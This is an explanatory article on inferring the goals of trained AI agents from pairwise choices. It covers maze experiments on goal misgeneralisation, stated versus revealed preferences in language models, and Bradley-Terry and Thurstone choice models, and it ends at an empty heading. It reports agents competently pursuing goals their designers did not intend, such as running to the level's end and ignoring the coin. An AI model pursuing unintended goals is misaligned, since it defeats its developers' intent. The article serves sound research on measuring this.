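# Inferring the goal preferences of trained AI agents from pairwise choices

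## Why choices between two goals are informative

Researchers can infer which goals a trained AI agent prefers by observing its choices between pairs of them. They offer the agent two goals, record which one it reaches or picks, and repeat this over many pairs. A statistical model then gives each option a score for how strongly the agent favours it. The options may be objects in a maze, described outcomes or tasks, and the agent may be a small neural network that moves through mazes or a large language model. The approach comes from economics and psychology, where researchers have long used choices to study people.

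Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a system to make sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of those numbers. In a maze, the agent might observe a picture of the grid, step in one of four directions and receive a reward when it touches the goal object. Developers also train language models this way, with written replies as the actions.

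Textbooks, including Murphy's, call maximising this sum the agent's goal. Training optimises the policy for that goal, but the finished policy may not pursue it in unfamiliar places, because training covers only some situations. Those situations, and how often each occurs, make up the training distribution. What the agent does in situations of a different kind is called out-of-distribution behaviour. For an agent trained on thousands of random mazes, a maze with new walls may still be within the distribution, but a maze containing an object it has never encountered is not.

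### What the reward leaves open

Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching red crosses, and every training maze contains one red cross and nothing else of interest. If the agent goes straight to the cross after training, it may have learnt to seek red things, crosses, or only red crosses. All three policies earn full reward in every training maze, so no amount of training data from these mazes can distinguish them. The agent's choice in a maze with a blue cross and a red plus can help show which one it learnt.

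| What the agent learnt to seek | Training maze: red cross | Test maze: blue cross and red plus |
|---|---|---|
| Red things | Reaches the red cross | Reaches the red plus |
| Crosses | Reaches the red cross | Reaches the blue cross |
| Only red crosses | Reaches the red cross | Reaches neither, or shows no steady choice |

Real agents rarely choose this consistently. An agent that responds to both colour and shape, but slightly more to colour, might take the red plus in 65 mazes out of 100, so researchers repeat each pairing and measure how often the agent chooses each object. They also count the episodes in which the agent reaches neither object, an outcome called the null option.

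Offering an agent two objects reveals more about its goals than offering one. An agent that reaches a lone blue cross may be seeking crosses, or it may touch whatever it finds. When a red plus is also within reach, the agent could use the same navigation skill to get to either object, so its choice ranks them. That ranking need not be sensible. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which fitted the choices of 298 maze agents, points out that the training objective does not constrain behaviour towards unfamiliar pairs.

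Goal generalisation concerns which goals an agent pursues in situations unlike its training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. For example, if the red-cross agent heads for the red plus, it has generalised well if its designers wanted a collector of red things, but misgeneralised if they wanted a collector of crosses. Choice data show what the agent pursues, but judging whether it has misgeneralised also requires knowing what the designers intended.

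Misgeneralisation also differs from goal misspecification, where the reward itself fails to capture what the designers want. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make this distinction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and add that both faults can occur in one system. Correcting the reward fixes misspecification but not misgeneralisation.

### Coins, cheese and yellow lines

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, dodges obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles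 skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The reward was correct, since the agent was rewarded only for getting the coin. But in every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same place. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere.

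"Go right" was a guess about what the agent had learnt, and "go to the wall at the end" fitted the same runs. Langosco and colleagues tested the two explanations by making the end wall permeable. The agent continued through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and helps to train the policy, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learnt different substitutes for the coin, so a goal inferred from the critic would have been wrong about the agent's behaviour, whereas choice tests measure the policy.

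The same group trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which reimplemented the maze, traces the idea for it to a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger. In another game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys, and trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

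The closest experiment to the red-cross example used a maze in which the agent learnt to reach a yellow diagonal line. At test time, the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It took the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Langosco and colleagues interpreted this as generalisation by colour rather than shape.

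Some of the 89% may reflect what the agent could see rather than what it preferred. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the picture to the agent's 64 by 64 pixels erased the line objects about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours, removed dead ends from the mazes and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the sequence of levels. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility cannot fully explain the preference.

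When the experimenters then replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents chose the line. This is more likely due to how computers encode colour than to a preference for shape, which the result alone would suggest. Yellow is a mixture of the red and green channels, and an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. Agents that rely on the red channel can detect the yellow gem but not the green line, while those that rely on the green channel can detect both and seem to favour the line. The channel an agent relies on is arbitrary and can change with a different seed.

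Further pairings supported the explanation but suggested it was incomplete. An agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, an order that a single colour channel does not easily explain. Finding these patterns required more than one pair of objects and more than one agent. A claim such as "this training procedure produces agents that prefer colour" has to be tested across many seeds.

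Langosco and colleagues also proposed a more general test that does not depend on offering two objects. It compares two explanations of an agent's path: either the agent is optimising some reward function, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule linking observations to actions. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation than under the second. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, compared with about 0.07 for the path of a policy that had merely got lost. The same calculation yields a probability for each candidate goal, but it requires a list of all the candidates and a prior probability for each. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it soon becomes intractable in large environments. Anyone who can run the agent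 can answer a narrower question by counting its choices between two known options.

### Choosing and saying

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. In 1938, Paul Samuelson suggested that economists define preference through choice, without referring to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), but they continued to infer preferences from choices.

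Unlike a maze agent, a language model can state its preferences as well as reveal them through its choices, and the two may not agree. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares models' answers to questions about general principles with their choices in concrete cases. For example, one question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, and the matching task was to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. Across 23 such principles, the probability that a model would follow a given principle shifted between the general question and the concrete cases by an average of 0.37 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Not every shift is an inconsistency. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the matching task told the model to be Peter and pick between two women.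 A model can hold a view about what people do and still play a Peter who does otherwise.

The gap between the values a model states and the values its choices reveal also depends on which answers the questions allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 language models, once from direct questions and once from choices in described dilemmas. When every question forced a choice, the rank correlation between the two lists was about 0.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions. When models could also give these neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. The rankings left out neutral answers, and many models gave few others, so this drop is better evidence that the models lacked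 preferences than that their preferences were reversed.

In both studies, the "revealed" preference is still an answer to a written question. Such an answer is closer to actual behavior than a general endorsement of fairness is, but it is not the same as watching an agent act.

A trained agent has a "preference" in the sense used here if, when offered two particular options, it regularly chooses one more often than the other. This does not imply that the agent feels, enjoys or desires anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who consider preferences to be states of mind deny that machines, plants and institutions have them, but accept that the behaviour of such things can have the structure of choice. The nature of human preferences is still disputed. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject the view that preferences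 merely redescribe behaviour and argue that they are as real as the unobserved entities of physics. Researchers can count which object a maze agent reaches without settling this dispute.

### A hidden number behind the choices

Counts of choices become more useful when they can be explained by something simpler, in this case a score for each option. The score is a latent variable, meaning that researchers don't observe it directly but infer it from the choices it explains.

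Suppose an agent reaches a red cross rather than a red plus in 73 out of 100 mazes, and a red plus rather than a blue cross in 73 out of another 100. Scores of 2 for the red cross, 1 for the red plus and 0 for the blue cross would explain both results, since equal gaps in score should produce equal counts. The scores also predict the result for the untested pair, the red cross and the blue cross. Their gap is twice as wide, so the agent should reach the red cross more often, in about 88 out of 100 mazes under the usual formula, in which the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in scores.

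The prediction would fail if the agent took the blue cross in most of those mazes. Its choices would then form a cycle, and no three numbers could reproduce them. Such a cycle need not be random noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shopper comparing three boxes of Christmas baubles, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The shopper prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. The shopper has a reason for each choice, but the reason changes from pair to pair. An agent could produce a cycle in the same way if it chose by colour in some pairs and by shape in others.

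Three objects form only three pairs, so giving each object a score barely simplifies the data. With 24 objects there are 276 pairs and still only 24 scores, so a good fit would mean that the agent's choices are highly ordered. It would not show that the network contains anything corresponding to a score. Psychologists face the same problem with traits they infer from test answers. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that the models behind such tests are coherent only if the latent variable really exists, and that causal claims about one person require a model of the processes within that person. By that standard, a score that predicts an agent's next choice is a good summary of its choices, but calling the score a cause requires further evidence about how the agent works.

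## Collecting the choices

Brown and Young trained each of their 298 agents to reach one goal object at a time, then put it in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one. Researchers who study language models use a similar method with written options, but they have far more pairs to compare, and different factors can disturb the choices.

### Mazes with two objects

Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid of cells. The generating program turns each cell into a wall with probability 0.2, starts again if the walls cut off any open cell, and puts the agent and the goal object in random open cells. The agent sees the maze as a 128 by 128 pixel colour image and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while each step that does not reach the goal earns -0.1. The episode also ends after 200 steps. Every episode uses a new maze, so memorising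 a route does not help.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method in reinforcement learning. PPO lets the agent act for a short stretch, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers it for those that turned out worse. To keep training stable, PPO limits the benefit of changing an action's probability in a single update. With Brown and Young's settings, a change of more than 20% brings no further benefit. A training stage lasts 3 million steps and keeps the same goal object throughout.

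The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 two-stage agents. For eight of these, the second goal was the same as the first. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the picture, so swapping one for the other would mostly repeat the same experiment. Single-channel colours also avoid the ambiguity that yellow caused in the earlier maze experiments.

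Another 190 agents were trained with distractors, which are objects that appear in the maze but earn no reward. A distractor can rule out some of the explanations that remain possible when the goal is the only object. If an agent has to reach a red cross while a red plus lies nearby, seeking anything red no longer earns full reward. With the first 108, this makes 298 agents, each trained once with one random seed.

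For the tests, Brown and Young added a fourth colour, green, and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes give 24 objects and 276 pairs. Half of the objects had never been any agent's goal, and the green circle and green hollow diamond shared neither colour nor shape with any goal. Only 66 pairs consist of two objects that had been goals. The 108 agents trained without distractors had never encountered two objects in the same maze.

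Every agent played 100 episodes with every pair of objects. Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps, which they called the null option. The three counts for a typical pair might be 60, 25 and 15. Each agent played 27,600 episodes, and the total across agents was more than 8 million, which was feasible only because the mazes are tiny and the agents are small.

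### Choices between written options

With a language model, researchers put the two options in a prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a list of 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Some concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others concern everyone, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They presented two of these at a time as options A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B", a format known as forced choice. They tested 23 models this way, 18 of them open source.

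They usually sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, which samples replies according to the model's own probabilities. At a temperature of 0, the model would give its most probable reply every time, so a 55% preference would look the same as a 99% one. They then swapped the order of the two outcomes and asked ten more times. An outcome's observed rate against the other is its share of the 20 answers.

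A maze agent reaches the red cross it chooses, but a language model that chooses a kayak by answering "A" does not receive one. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) narrowed this gap by offering a model two tasks and letting it choose which one to complete. The stakes are still low, but the choice determines what the model does next. The pool of 6,000 tasks included real users' requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests of the kind that models tend to refuse.

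| | Objects in a maze | Described outcomes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 24 | 500 | 6,000 |
| Possible pairs | 276 | 124,750 | About 18 million |
| How the agent chooses | Walks to an object | Names the outcome it prefers | Picks a task to complete |
| Guard against position effects | Random placement | Both orders for every pair | Random order for each pair |
| If it chooses neither | Counts as the null option | The format forbids it | The model may refuse |

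### Which pairs to ask about

Asking about all 124,750 pairs of outcomes 20 times each would take about 2.5 million answers per model. In the version of their paper for the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues set the default number of pairs at 2*N* log₂ *N* for *N* outcomes. For 500 outcomes this is about 9,000 pairs, or 7% of the total, and each outcome takes part in about 36 of them. An algorithm chooses the pairs as it goes along:

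1. It starts with a random regular graph, a network in which each outcome is a point, each line joins two outcomes to compare, and every point has the same number of lines. No outcome starts out neglected.
2. It asks the model about these pairs and fits a first set of scores.
3. For every pair it has not yet asked about, it computes the gap between the two scores and the total number of comparisons the two outcomes have had so far.
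4. It keeps the pairs that rank low on both measures and draws a batch from them at random. If too few pairs qualify, it loosens the limits, and it fills any remaining places with random pairs.
5. It asks about the new batch, fits the scores again on all the answers, and returns to step 3 for a set number of rounds.

The algorithm favors pairs with close scores because answers about them are more informative. If a model chooses one outcome over another at a rate of *p*, under the usual formula the information that one answer gives about the gap in scores is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0475 for a pair that splits 95 to 5, so one answer about the first pair gives about as much information as five about the second. The algorithm also favors outcomes with few comparisons, which stops it from using all its queries on one part of the ranking where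 many scores are close. Mazeika and colleagues report that the procedure gives more accurate scores than random selection with the same number of queries.

The drawback of this saving is that the algorithm selects pairs on the assumption that scores describe the model's preferences, so it seldom asks about a pair whose scores are far apart. If a model ranked a kayak far below a horse but would still choose the kayak when offered just those two, the algorithm might never detect it. The random pairs in the first step give some protection against this. An optional last step gives none, because it fills in unasked pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions and then refits the scores. Brown and Young's data don't have this problem, because every agent faced every pair.

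### How precise an observed rate is

An observed rate is an estimate of how often the agent would choose an option over many more trials. If the true rate is *p* and the *n* trials are independent, the standard error of the observed rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is largest when *p* is one half:

- 100 episodes in a maze give a standard error of 5 percentage points.
- Ten answers to one prompt give about 16 points.
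- Twenty answers, ten in each order, give about 11 points.

Therefore, an agent with no preference between two objects may well reach one of them 55 times out of 100. A language model that answers at random will choose the same outcome in 14 or more of its 20 answers for about 12% of pairs. The null option makes maze results noisier. If an agent reaches neither object in 60 of its 100 episodes, only 40 episodes can be used to rank the two, and the standard error of that ranking rises to about 8 points.

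Sampling error can make an indifferent agent look decisive. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a model that answers "A" or "B" by tossing a fair coin. They measured its average confidence, which is the share of answers that go to the more popular outcome in each pair, as 58.7%, although the true value is 50%. Chance accounts for the whole difference, since the more frequent side of a fair coin comes up 58.8% of the time on average in 20 tosses. With 100 tosses, the figure would be 54%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average confidence of 90.3%, so its answers were far from random, but the baseline for such a figure is in the high fifties, not 50%.

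A score is more precise than the rate for a single pair because it draws on many pairs. Each maze object appears in 23 pairs, and so in 2,300 episodes per agent, and each described outcome collects about 720 answers. Averaging over this many trials reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that acts in the same direction every time.

### Distance, dead ends and refusals

In a maze, the most obvious such influence is distance. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, and Brown and Young's training also discounted rewards by 5% for each step of delay. A goal five steps away is therefore worth 0.44, and one ten steps away is worth −0.11. An agent that had learnt to seek two objects equally would do best to take the nearer one.

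Placing both objects at random ensures that neither is nearer on average, so distance cannot create a false preference, but it can still hide a real one. An agent that always takes the nearer object will reach each of them about half the time, as would an agent that chooses at random. An agent that prefers red, but not enough to walk six extra steps for it, might reach the red object in 70 mazes out of 100. That rate reflects both how strongly the agent favours red and how much the objects' distances from it usually differ. Comparing only mazes in which the two objects are equally far away would separate these effects, but would leave fewer episodes per pair.

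The maze builder rejects mazes with cut-off cells, so walls never put an object out of reach. But in a narrow corridor, the agent may have to cross one object to get to the other, and only the first one it touches counts. Because placement is random, each object is equally likely to block the other, so these cases push the observed rates towards one half without favouring either object.

The null option is harder to interpret. No route in a maze of 64 cells needs more than 63 moves, so an agent that reaches neither object in 200 steps had enough time to do so. It may have no interest in either object, it may be stuck going back and forth in a corner, or it may fail to recognise an object, which is a particular risk with black objects because the walls are black too. Conversely, an agent that wanders aimlessly for 200 steps in such a small maze will often bump into an object it was not seeking.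 The share of null outcomes therefore depends on competence as well as preference.

A refusal is the closest thing to a null outcome for language models. An earlier report on the task-choice method, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests, 34% on security and legal topics, and 26% on attempts to manipulate models. It concludes that these refusals probably distorted the fitted scores.

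Suppose a model is offered a harmful and a harmless task 100 times, picks the harmless one 60 times and the harmful one 5 times, and refuses 35 times. If we leave out the refusals, it picked the harmless task 92% of the time. But if it refused because it had picked the harmful task and then would not carry it out, it picked the harmless task only 60% of the time. If it refused simply because the prompt contained a harmful request, those 35 trials don't show which task it prefers. Recording refusals as a third outcome, as Brown and Young do with the null option, would at least keep this information in the data. Forced choice between described outcomes avoids the problem by not allowing a third answer, but a model with no preference then has to answer as if it had one.

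### The pull of the letter A

A language model's answer may also depend on details of the prompt unrelated to the options. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their measurements on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors and odd punctuation, with different wordings of the question, and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of "A" and "B". They also placed the question after long extracts of unrelated programming work. The scores from the different versions correlated strongly. This is better evidence for the broad ranking than for the order of close pairs, because when a list runs from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000, two versions can agree very well overall and still rank close options, such as the kayak and the horse, differently.

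The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had no strong preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". If researchers always used the same order, they would mistake this tendency for a preference. Using both orders equally often cancels it, because a model that answers "A" all 20 times then chooses each outcome ten times. Gilg and colleagues instead randomized the order of each pair, which cancels the tendency only on average. In the earlier report on their method, each task had about 15 comparisons, so some tasks will have appeared in the favoured position noticeably more often than others.

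Mazeika and colleagues argue that when the format gives a model no way to report indifference, the model expresses it by always answering "A". They offered GPT-4o a choice between a car and $3,000, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Its choice depended on the order only at the middle sum, where one would expect indifference. They also found that averaging over the two orders made the fitted scores better at predicting choices not used in the fit, across a wide range of models. Order effects were rarer in larger models, which had firmer preferences.

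This evidence shows that the letter determines the model's choice when preferences are weak. It does not show that the model has no preference in those cases, or that it uses the letter to express anything. A constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern, because it would decide every pair in which the preference was too weak to overcome it.

Averaging over both orders removes the bias towards a letter, but it can also shrink a real preference in the scores. Suppose a model would choose one outcome over another 73% of the time without any such bias, which corresponds to a gap in scores of 1. Suppose also that the letter "A" adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever outcome it labels. The model will then choose its preferred outcome 98% of the time when it is option A, but only 12% of the time when it is option B. The average is 55%, which looks almost like indifference. A choice model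 with a separate term for position could recover the full gap from the same answers.

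## Models that turn choices into scores

To recover that gap, researchers need a choice model, a formula that turns scores into choice probabilities. The most common one, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from the late 1920s, when the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used it to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 while working on taste tests.

### The Bradley–Terry model

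The model gives each option a positive strength. When an agent chooses between A and B, the probability that it takes A is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A over B) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B))

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, the agent takes A three times out of four. The score *s* is the natural logarithm of the strength, which turns the ratio into a difference:

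P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))))

The Bradley–Terry model is simpler when written in log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so 50% has a logit of 0 and 73% has a logit of about 1. In the model, the logit of P(A over B) is *s*(A) − *s*(B).

Working in log-odds also corrects for a preference for the letter A. The rates of 98% and 12% in that example correspond to log-odds of about 4 and −2, which average 1, the true gap. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes a version of the model with a separate term for the order of the options. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a version to analyse 2,038 human votes between pairs of data analyses written by language models.

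### What Boltzmann-rationality requires

An agent whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula is Boltzmann-rational. For any three options, its choices satisfy this condition:

logit P(A over C) = logit P(A over B) + logit P(B over C)

In the Bradley–Terry model, logit P(A over B) is *s*(A) − *s*(B), the difference between the two options' scores. The model therefore implies that logit P(A over C) = logit P(A over B) + logit P(B over C), because the right-hand side is (*s*(A) − *s*(B)) + (*s*(B) − *s*(C)) and B's score cancels. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this condition in 1955, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that the model follows from it. If we take any option R as a reference and define every other option's score as its logit against R, the condition gives logit P(A over B) = logit P(A over R) + logit P(R over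 B), which is *s*(A) − *s*(B). Scores of this kind therefore exist exactly when the condition holds for every three options.

The condition demands much more than an absence of cycles. Suppose an agent takes A over B in 73% of trials and B over C in 73%. The rate at which it may take A over C depends on how strict a rule we apply:

| Rule | Permitted rate for A over C |
|---|---|
| Majority choices form no cycle | 50% or more |
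| Strong stochastic transitivity | 73% or more |
| Boltzmann-rationality | 88% |

If an agent usually chooses A over B and B over C, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. An agent that chose A over C in 60% of trials, but chose A over B or B over C more often than that, would break this rule even though it still ranked A above B and B above C.

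If the condition holds, 24 scores can replace the 276 pair probabilities for Brown and Young's objects, and only 23 of the scores are free because only the differences between them matter. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that using scores makes the model less expressive, because it rules out cycles. Tests are needed to show whether a trained agent's choices are orderly enough for scores to replace the pair probabilities.

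### The Elo scale

Brown and Young report their scores in Elo points, the units of the chess rating system devised by Arpad Elo. If *V* is an object's Elo score, the formula is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*(A) − *V*(B))/400))

The Elo system uses the Bradley–Terry model with powers of 10 instead of *e* and divides rating differences by 400, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of Bradley–Terry score equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

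| Gap in score | Gap in Elo points | Odds | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 174 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 2.3 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The 400 is an arbitrary constant that doesn't reflect anything about the agent. Sun and colleagues convert Bradley–Terry scores to a similar scale for their leaderboard, using a formula in which the centre and spread are constants that the user chooses.

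### Thurstone's varying impressions

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a different model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He considered people who compare things such as handwriting samples and sometimes reverse their judgement of the same two samples. He supposed that the impression a sample makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution on a suitable scale, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at the time.

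Mazeika and colleagues use this model for the choices of language models. Each outcome has a mean score μ and a variance σ²:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The formula assumes the two impressions vary independently. Thurstone's full law also includes a correlation between them, but he noted that a separate correlation for every pair would leave more unknowns than equations.

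Fitting a variance for each outcome means estimating about 1,000 numbers rather than 500 for Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes, but it lets Thurstone's model describe outcomes that draw unusually erratic answers. Suppose A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. The model then predicts A over B 63% of the time, B over C 92% of the time, and A over C only 74% of the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, so no Bradley–Terry scores could match them. But Thurstone's model still cannot produce a cycle of majority choices, because it always predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will be chosen more than half the time.

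When all the variances are equal, the two models are almost the same. Fang and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry model can also be interpreted as describing varying impressions, but with variation that follows a slightly lopsided Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that it will choose A over C 88% of the time and Thurstone's predicts 89%, a difference that would take thousands of trials to detect. The predictions differ more at the extremes. If both rates are 95%, the agent should choose C over A about once in 360 trials under Bradley–Terry and once in 2,000 under Thurstone. Bradley cites a comparison on preferences between typewriter carbon papers in which the two models gave very similar results. Whether to give each option its own variance therefore matters more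 than which of the two distributions to use.

### Reaching neither object

An agent in a maze may reach neither object. Brown and Young handle this by treating "neither" as a third option with a score of 0, and so a strength of 1. The three probabilities are then:

- P(A) = exp(*s*(A)) / (exp(*s*(A)) + exp(*s*(B)) + 1)
- P(B) = exp(*s*(B)) / (exp(*s*(A)) + exp(*s*(B)) + 1)
- P(neither) = 1 / (exp(*s*(A)) + exp(*s*(B)) + 1)

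This formula is known as a softmax. To get from counts to scores, Brown and Young mask each outcome in turn and compare the other two. Suppose 60 episodes end at A, 20 at B and 20 at neither:

1. Without "neither", A has 60 of the remaining 80 episodes, a rate of 0.75 over B.
2. Without B, A has 60 of 80, a rate of 0.75 over "neither".
3. Without A, B has 20 of 40, a rate of 0.5 over "neither".

Odds of 3 to 1 over the null option give A a score of ln 3, about 1.10, or 191 Elo points. B has even odds against the null option, so it scores 0. Putting these scores back into the softmax returns 60% for A, 20% for B and 20% for the null option.

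The match is perfect because two scores can reproduce any three such counts, so testing the model requires pairing B with other objects too. If the agent chooses B as often as the null option when B is paired with A, but three times as often as the null option when B is paired with C, no single score for B will fit both results.

A null outcome is different from a tie, which statisticians model separately. In Roger Davidson's 1970 model, which Bradley describes, a tie is most likely when two options are equally strong, however strong they are. In the softmax, "neither" is most likely when both options score low. Its probability is 6% if both score 2, 33% if both score 0 and 79% if both score −2. A language model's answer of "equal" is closer to a tie, so counting it as a null outcome would be a mistake.

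Sometimes neither option is better overall because each is better in a different way. A single score cannot distinguish this from indifference. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let human experts label two courses of action as incomparable. They infer several scores for each course of action instead of one.

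### Which changes to the scores matter

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Researchers therefore have to fix the zero point by convention. Sun and colleagues make the scores sum to zero, and others set one option's score to zero.

These conventions work for ranking options within one agent, but they hide differences between agents. Suppose one agent ends 60 episodes at A, 20 at B and 20 at neither, and another ends 6 at A, 2 at B and 92 at neither. Both choose A in three quarters of the episodes that end at A or B, so scores that sum to zero would be identical. If the null option, ending at neither, is set to zero instead, the first agent's scores for A and B are 1.10 and 0, and the second's are −2.73 and −3.83. The gap between A and B is still 1.10, but the second agent's scores are lower because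 it seldom reaches either one.

An object scores 0 if the agent reaches it as often as it reaches nothing within 200 steps. A shorter time limit would produce more null outcomes and lower the scores, even if the agent had not changed.

Multiplying the scores changes the predictions. Doubling them, for example, turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the choice rate from 73% to 88%. In the simplest economic theory of utility, by contrast, any scores that preserve the ranking are equally good. But a wide gap may mean either a strong preference or unusually consistent behaviour, because choice rates depend only on the ratio of preference to noise. Two agents with the same taste for red could have different gaps if one of them navigates more reliably. The ambiguity is explicit in Thurstone's model, where doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged.

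### A second red cross

The softmax assumes that adding an option does not change the odds between the others. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a version of this assumption as his choice axiom in 1959. Critics give the example of a traveller who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If a blue bus starts running on the same route, the traveller should still drive about half the time, but the axiom implies that the probability of driving falls to a third.

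The same problem arises in a maze when one object nearly duplicates another. Suppose an agent reaches a red cross in 45% of mazes, a blue ring in 45% and neither in 10%, so that both objects score 1.50. If a second cross in a slightly different red also scores 1.50, the softmax predicts 31% for each of the three objects and 7% for neither. But if the agent in effect chooses a shape before an object, the ring should keep its 45% and the crosses should get 22.5% each. The agent would then reach the original cross half as often as the ring, rather than equally often. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Luce recognised that choices made in several stages would probably depend on how the stages group the options.

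The axiom can still hold when there are duplicates. An agent that heads for the nearest object, whatever its kind, would reach all three about equally often, as the softmax predicts. The result depends on whether the randomness in the agent's choices comes from where the objects are or from which kind of object it pursues in that episode.

Brown and Young's test mazes never contain three objects, so this situation does not arise, but the assumption also covers the null option. If an agent reaches a lone red cross in 90 mazes out of 100, the cross's score is ln 9, or 2.20. With a second red cross in the maze, the softmax predicts that the agent will reach neither only 5% of the time. But if the 10 failures happened because the agent got stuck in a corner, a second cross might not help. The agent would then reach each cross in 45 mazes and neither in 10, and the original cross's score would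 appear to be ln 4.5, or 1.50. A fitted score averages over such effects, since every object has 23 different partners.

### Scores built from features

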